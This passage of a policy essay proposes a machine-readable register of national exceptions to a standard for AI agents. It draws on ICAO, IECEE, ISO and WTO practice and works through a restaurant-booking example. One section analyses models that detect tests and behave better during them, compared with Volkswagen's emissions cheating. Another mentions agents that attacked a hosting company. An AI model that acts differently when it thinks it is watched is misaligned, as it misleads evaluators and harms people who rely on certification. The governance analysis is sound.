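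Services in several countries could similarly stop accepting agents that run on a faulty model, as long as agents disclose which model they use. This would not work as well for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies and operators can lie about which model their agent runs on.

### Operators who do not identify themselves

A criminal will not register an agent under their own name. Hadfield and colleagues describe a recent attack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but later attacks may be harder to trace, because a malicious operator may hide evidence of its involvement, or an AI without a human principal may run on poorly monitored computers.

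Aircraft can also hide their identity, and ADS-B, the system that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and position, does not verify who sent a message. But an airliner with its transponder off still appears on primary radar as an unknown object, whereas an agent without an identifier can look like an ordinary customer on a website. To detect the agent, the website would have to ask all customers to prove that they are human, which Hadfield and colleagues list among the drawbacks of identity systems.

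Identifiers can be worthwhile even if they help catch few criminals. Once most honest agents carry one, a restaurant can offer easier terms to agents with identifiers and demand full payment in advance from the rest. This helps prevent unpaid bills but does little to stop an attacker who wants to break into the restaurant's computers.

An identifier can also lead to an owner that cannot pay for the loss. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a form of company that people own but only agents operate, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. They warn that people might use legal personhood for agents to escape liability. If the Nairobi agent belonged to such a company with no money, the restaurant could trace the owner and still not recover its loss.

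### Tests that a model recognizes

Some advanced models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Suppose the Nairobi agent overbooks once in 200 ordinary bookings but only once in 2,000 when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of test runs. The laboratory would then measure about one fault in 1,050 runs. A test of 600 runs would have about a 43% chance of revealing the fault, compared with 95% if the agent behaved as it does in ordinary use. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the ordinary rate of one in 200.

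The closest precedent comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. For agents, the equivalent is evidence from real use, such as unannounced test bookings, the regular reports that Hadfield and colleagues propose, and complaints from restaurants, though complaints arrive only after the harm has occurred.

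Process audits do not solve this either, since a model may respond differently to prompts nobody tried before certification, as Wasi and colleagues note. Of the six differences, this one most weakens any plan to copy ICAO's audits, because the states with the fewest specialists would depend most on the test result.

### How electrical certification, ISO and the WTO record deviations

ICAO's list of differences is only one way to record national exceptions. IECEE, a certification system run by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), handles them product by product. Under the process described in IECEE's *About the CB Scheme*, a manufacturer chooses one national certification body to test a product, such as a kettle, against the IEC standard. If the manufacturer asks, that body can also test the product against the declared differences of each country where the manufacturer wants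 to sell it. Certification bodies in those countries typically accept the results without further testing, though they may ask for a sample to confirm that it is the same product.

IECEE (2006) defines a national difference as a requirement that a product could fail even though it meets the international standard. An IEC requirement that a country has not implemented also counts as a difference. The scheme has a separate category, "special national conditions", for things that a country can't change even over a long period, such as its climate. Ethiopia's calendar would fit this category in an agent standard, because it would not make sense to ask Ethiopia for a compliance date.

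The scheme's public pages show how useful such a record can be, and how a gap in it can mislead. IECEE's *IEC 62368-1:2018* (2018), which covers the safety of audio, video and computer equipment, lists 20 declarations dated from February 2020 to July 2024. A shared set of European differences applies to 34 countries. But IECEE's *IEC 60799:2018/AMD1:2022* (2022), the page for an amendment on power cords, has only the words "No information declared" in place of a list of differences. A manufacturer cannot tell whether every country follows the amendment or no country has replied. IECEE takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the declarations, and only members can see the details, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

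Under IECEE's rules for electrical equipment, a certificate for an older edition of a standard stays valid as long as the product does not change. That works for a kettle but not for an agent whose supplier replaces the model every few weeks. IECEE's rule on components applies better to agents. A power supply may have its own certificate, but a medical device that contains it still needs a complete evaluation. Similarly, a model's test results should not automatically carry over to every agent built on it.

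ISO and the IEC also label national standards according to how closely they follow an international one. ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005) defines three labels:

- **Identical (IDT):** The technical content and structure are the same, apart from small editorial changes. Anything that complies with one standard also complies with the other.
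- **Modified (MOD):** The national standard has technical deviations, but it identifies and explains them.
- **Not equivalent (NEQ):** The standards differ and the changes are not clearly identified, or little of the international standard remains. This does not count as adoption.

The guide, which ISO reviewed in 2023 and kept in force, warns that small deviations can add up. Suppose an international standard lets agents use either of two types of digital signature, and Kenya adopts only the first while China adopts only the second. Each country's standard is a modified version of the same text, but neither country's software can check the other's signatures. A register therefore has to record what each state supports as well as how far its standard departs from the international text.

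ISO/IEC also expect clearly marked deviations to disappear over time, because people will keep asking whether they are still necessary, while hidden ones may outlast their purpose. This is plausible, but the guide offers no data, and some of ICAO's differences have persisted for years despite being visible.

The labels apply to voluntary standards. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires earlier notice for binding regulations. If a proposed regulation departs from an international standard and may significantly affect trade, the government must notify other members and give them time to comment while it can still change the text. A WTO committee can also grant developing countries specific, time-limited exceptions to the agreement's obligations. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which includes these rules, requires members to drop a regulation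 once the circumstances or objectives behind it no longer exist. ICAO has no comparable rule for ending a difference.

### A register that software can read

An exceptions register for agents could combine IECEE's detail, ISO's labels and the WTO's time limits. States would make declarations about individual functions, such as checking an agent's owner or testing its conduct, because a single grade for a country would hide too much. One of Kenya's entries might look like this:

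```json
{
  "state": "Kenya",
  "function": "behavior-testing",
  "standard_version": "1.2",
  "status": "partial",
  "reason": "capacity",
  "accepted_instead": "foreign-laboratory-report",
  "valid_until": "2028-12-31",
  "evidence": "self-declared"
}
```

The status could be full, stricter, equivalent, partial, none or unknown. It would default to "unknown" if a state has made no declaration or its declaration has expired. This reverses ICAO's practice, in which a state that declares nothing is legally bound and looks the same as one that complies. Permanent conditions, such as a state's calendar, would need only occasional review.

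The "reason" field would show whether a state lacks the capacity, has chosen a different rule or has no use for the function. A restaurant's software should ignore this field, because the restaurant faces the same risk whatever the reason. Donors and other governments would use the field to decide whether to offer help, ask questions or leave the state alone.

Each government would sign its entries, so anyone could keep a copy and detect changes. With 193 states, 20 functions and 500 bytes per entry, the whole register would take up about 1.9 megabytes. A hotel with an unreliable connection could download it overnight and check agents against it all day.

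### The Shenzhen booking with declared exceptions

The Nairobi company's agent requests an outdoor table for two in Shenzhen and presents an Estonian identifier. Suppose Kenya, China and Estonia have made the following imaginary declarations.

| Function | Declaration | What the restaurant's software does |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the agent's owner | Estonia: full, with an independent audit | Accepts the identifier |
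| Naming the owner after harm | Estonia: equivalent, but requires an Estonian court order | Asks for a $20 deposit, because recovering a loss would be slow |
| Testing the agent's conduct | Kenya: partial until the end of 2028; accepts foreign laboratory reports | Allows one table at a time unless the agent has a report |
| Exchanging messages | Kenya: full; China: equivalent, through a gateway | Sends messages through the gateway |
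| Consent to payment | China: stricter; the customer must confirm every deposit | Waits for the customer's confirmation |

The software would reach its decision in five steps:

1. It reads the agent's credential, which names the Estonian registry and the operator's home country, and checks the signatures.
2. It looks up which functions this request needs. A question about opening hours needs only message exchange, while a booking needs all five.
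3. It finds the responsible state's entry for each function and checks that the entry is still valid.
4. It compares each entry with the restaurant's own policy, which gives one of three results: accept, limit or refuse.
5. It applies all the limits together. A single refusal blocks the request.

The restaurant accepts the booking but limits it to one table and requires the customer to confirm a $20 deposit. If the same agent asked for a private room for 60 guests, the software would refuse, because the restaurant's policy for large bookings requires a laboratory report. The Nairobi company could meet that requirement by paying for a test abroad. Evidence about an individual agent should take priority over its country's entry, much as the EU removed Garuda from its list of banned airlines while other Indonesian airlines stayed on it.

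Few restaurants would write these policies themselves, so a booking platform or payment company would probably set the defaults. The easiest default is to refuse any agent whose country has declared an exception, which would penalize countries for being honest. The standard could require services to consider only the functions a request needs, and large platforms could publish how often they refuse agents from each country. Neither measure would stop a platform from deciding that serving customers from a small market isn't worth the effort.

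### When a state hides an exception

Suppose the Estonian registry has stopped checking whether its companies still exist, but Estonia's entry is still marked "full". The Nairobi company closed a year ago, and a fraudster has taken over its agent. The restaurant's software requires a $20 deposit, on the assumption that the restaurant can recover the rest of any loss from the owner. When nobody turns up, the restaurant loses $100 in food and trade, keeps the deposit and has nobody to pursue for the other $80. If Estonia had declared the exception, the software would have required $100 in advance.

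Once restaurants found out, they would have reason to doubt Estonia's other entries, and honest companies with Estonian identifiers would face larger deposits too.

The register can make hiding an exception less attractive. In the earlier pilot license example, declaring an exception meant a loss of 10 and a hidden exception had a one-in-five chance of discovery, so the penalty for hiding it had to exceed 40. If services report every failed attempt to trace an owner, and this raises the chance of discovery to one in two, the penalty only has to exceed 10. If services also respond to declared exceptions with a small limit instead of a refusal, and this reduces the loss from declaring to 4, the penalty only has to exceed 4.

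As a penalty, the state could lose "full" status for that function until an outside auditor confirms that it complies. An independent panel would have to review the reports first. Otherwise, a rival registry could file false complaints to win Estonia's customers.

### Illustration: how gaps add up across countries

Declared exceptions show where states depart from a standard, but they do not make the standard work everywhere. Suppose 70% of states support a function, each state's support is independent of the others', and every combination of states is equally common. The chance that both states in a two-state link support the function is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance that all three states in a chain such as Kenya, Estonia and China support it is 0.7³, or about 34%. For the function to work in 90% of three-state chains, nearly 97% of states would have to support it.

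Real traffic would not be spread so evenly. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Two-state links with full support | Three-state chains with full support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent support, evenly spread traffic | 49% | 34% |
| Supporting states account for 95% of traffic | 90% | 86% |
| Half of traffic stays within blocs whose members all make the same choice | 60% | 52% |
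| A gateway supplies the function for half of the other states | 72% | 61% |
| One registry in a supporting state serves every chain | 49% | 49% |

Concentrated traffic helps most in this example, but the high percentages are shares of bookings. A standard could work for nine out of ten bookings while 30% of states, probably the poorer ones, could not use the function at all. A shared registry carries a different risk, because every chain would fail if the registry's own state dropped the function.

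The gateway row applies mainly to communication. As with datalink, a gateway can translate a message that exists in both systems, but it cannot check an agent's owner if no registry has done so, or supply a missing behavior test. States without their own registry or laboratory would need a foreign one to do this.

### Rules that admit no exception

Some exceptions would make the register itself useless. Others would expose people in other countries to harm that they could not avoid by reading it. A rule should allow no exceptions if breaking it has one of these effects and every state can afford to follow it, either alone or with a foreign provider. Four rules meet this test reasonably well:

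- A registry must never assign the same identifier to two unrelated operators.
- A registry must not label an owner as checked unless someone has made the check. It may still issue an identifier with the label "unchecked".
- A registry must publish canceled identifiers in the common format. States could declare different time limits for doing so.
- Each state must name a contact who can receive urgent reports about an agent attacking systems abroad, and must not exempt its operators from responsibility for such attacks.

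These rules would apply when an agent deals with someone in another country, much as ICAO's rules of the air apply without exception over the high seas. Kenya could still experiment with anonymous agents within its own borders.

A fifth rule might cover the riskiest actions. Flanagan points out that whether a service needs to identify an agent at all depends on the problem it wants to solve. An unchecked identifier may be enough to book a restaurant table, but a company that synthesizes DNA should not accept an agent's order unless it can trace the order to a person or organization. The duty would fall mainly on the company, so a state with a weak registry would not have to fix the registry first. Researchers in that state would need to register abroad to order through an agent, or else order in person.

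The main objection is that even a short list could exclude the poorest states. Outside checks themselves need not be expensive. IECEE charges joining fees of 3,000 Swiss francs for a country's member body and 1,000 each for a certification body and a laboratory. At its daily rates, a three-day visit by a lead assessor and two colleagues costs another 9,750 francs, for a total of 14,750 before travel and annual dues. Running a competent registry or laboratory costs far more. A state that could not afford its own registry could recognize a foreign one and name an official as its contact.

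Enforcement is a harder problem, because few services would block every agent from the United States or China over a broken rule. The first three rules need little enforcement, since large states also benefit from unique identifiers and accurate labels. The ban on exempting attackers needs more, because a government that uses agents for espionage may sign the rule and ignore it, and the register would not show the violation until someone traced an attack.

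Compulsory behavior testing does not belong on the list yet. Many states could not carry it out, and a model that detects that it is being tested could pass without being safe. Governments can still require tests for agents that use services in their territory, and declare them as stricter national rules.
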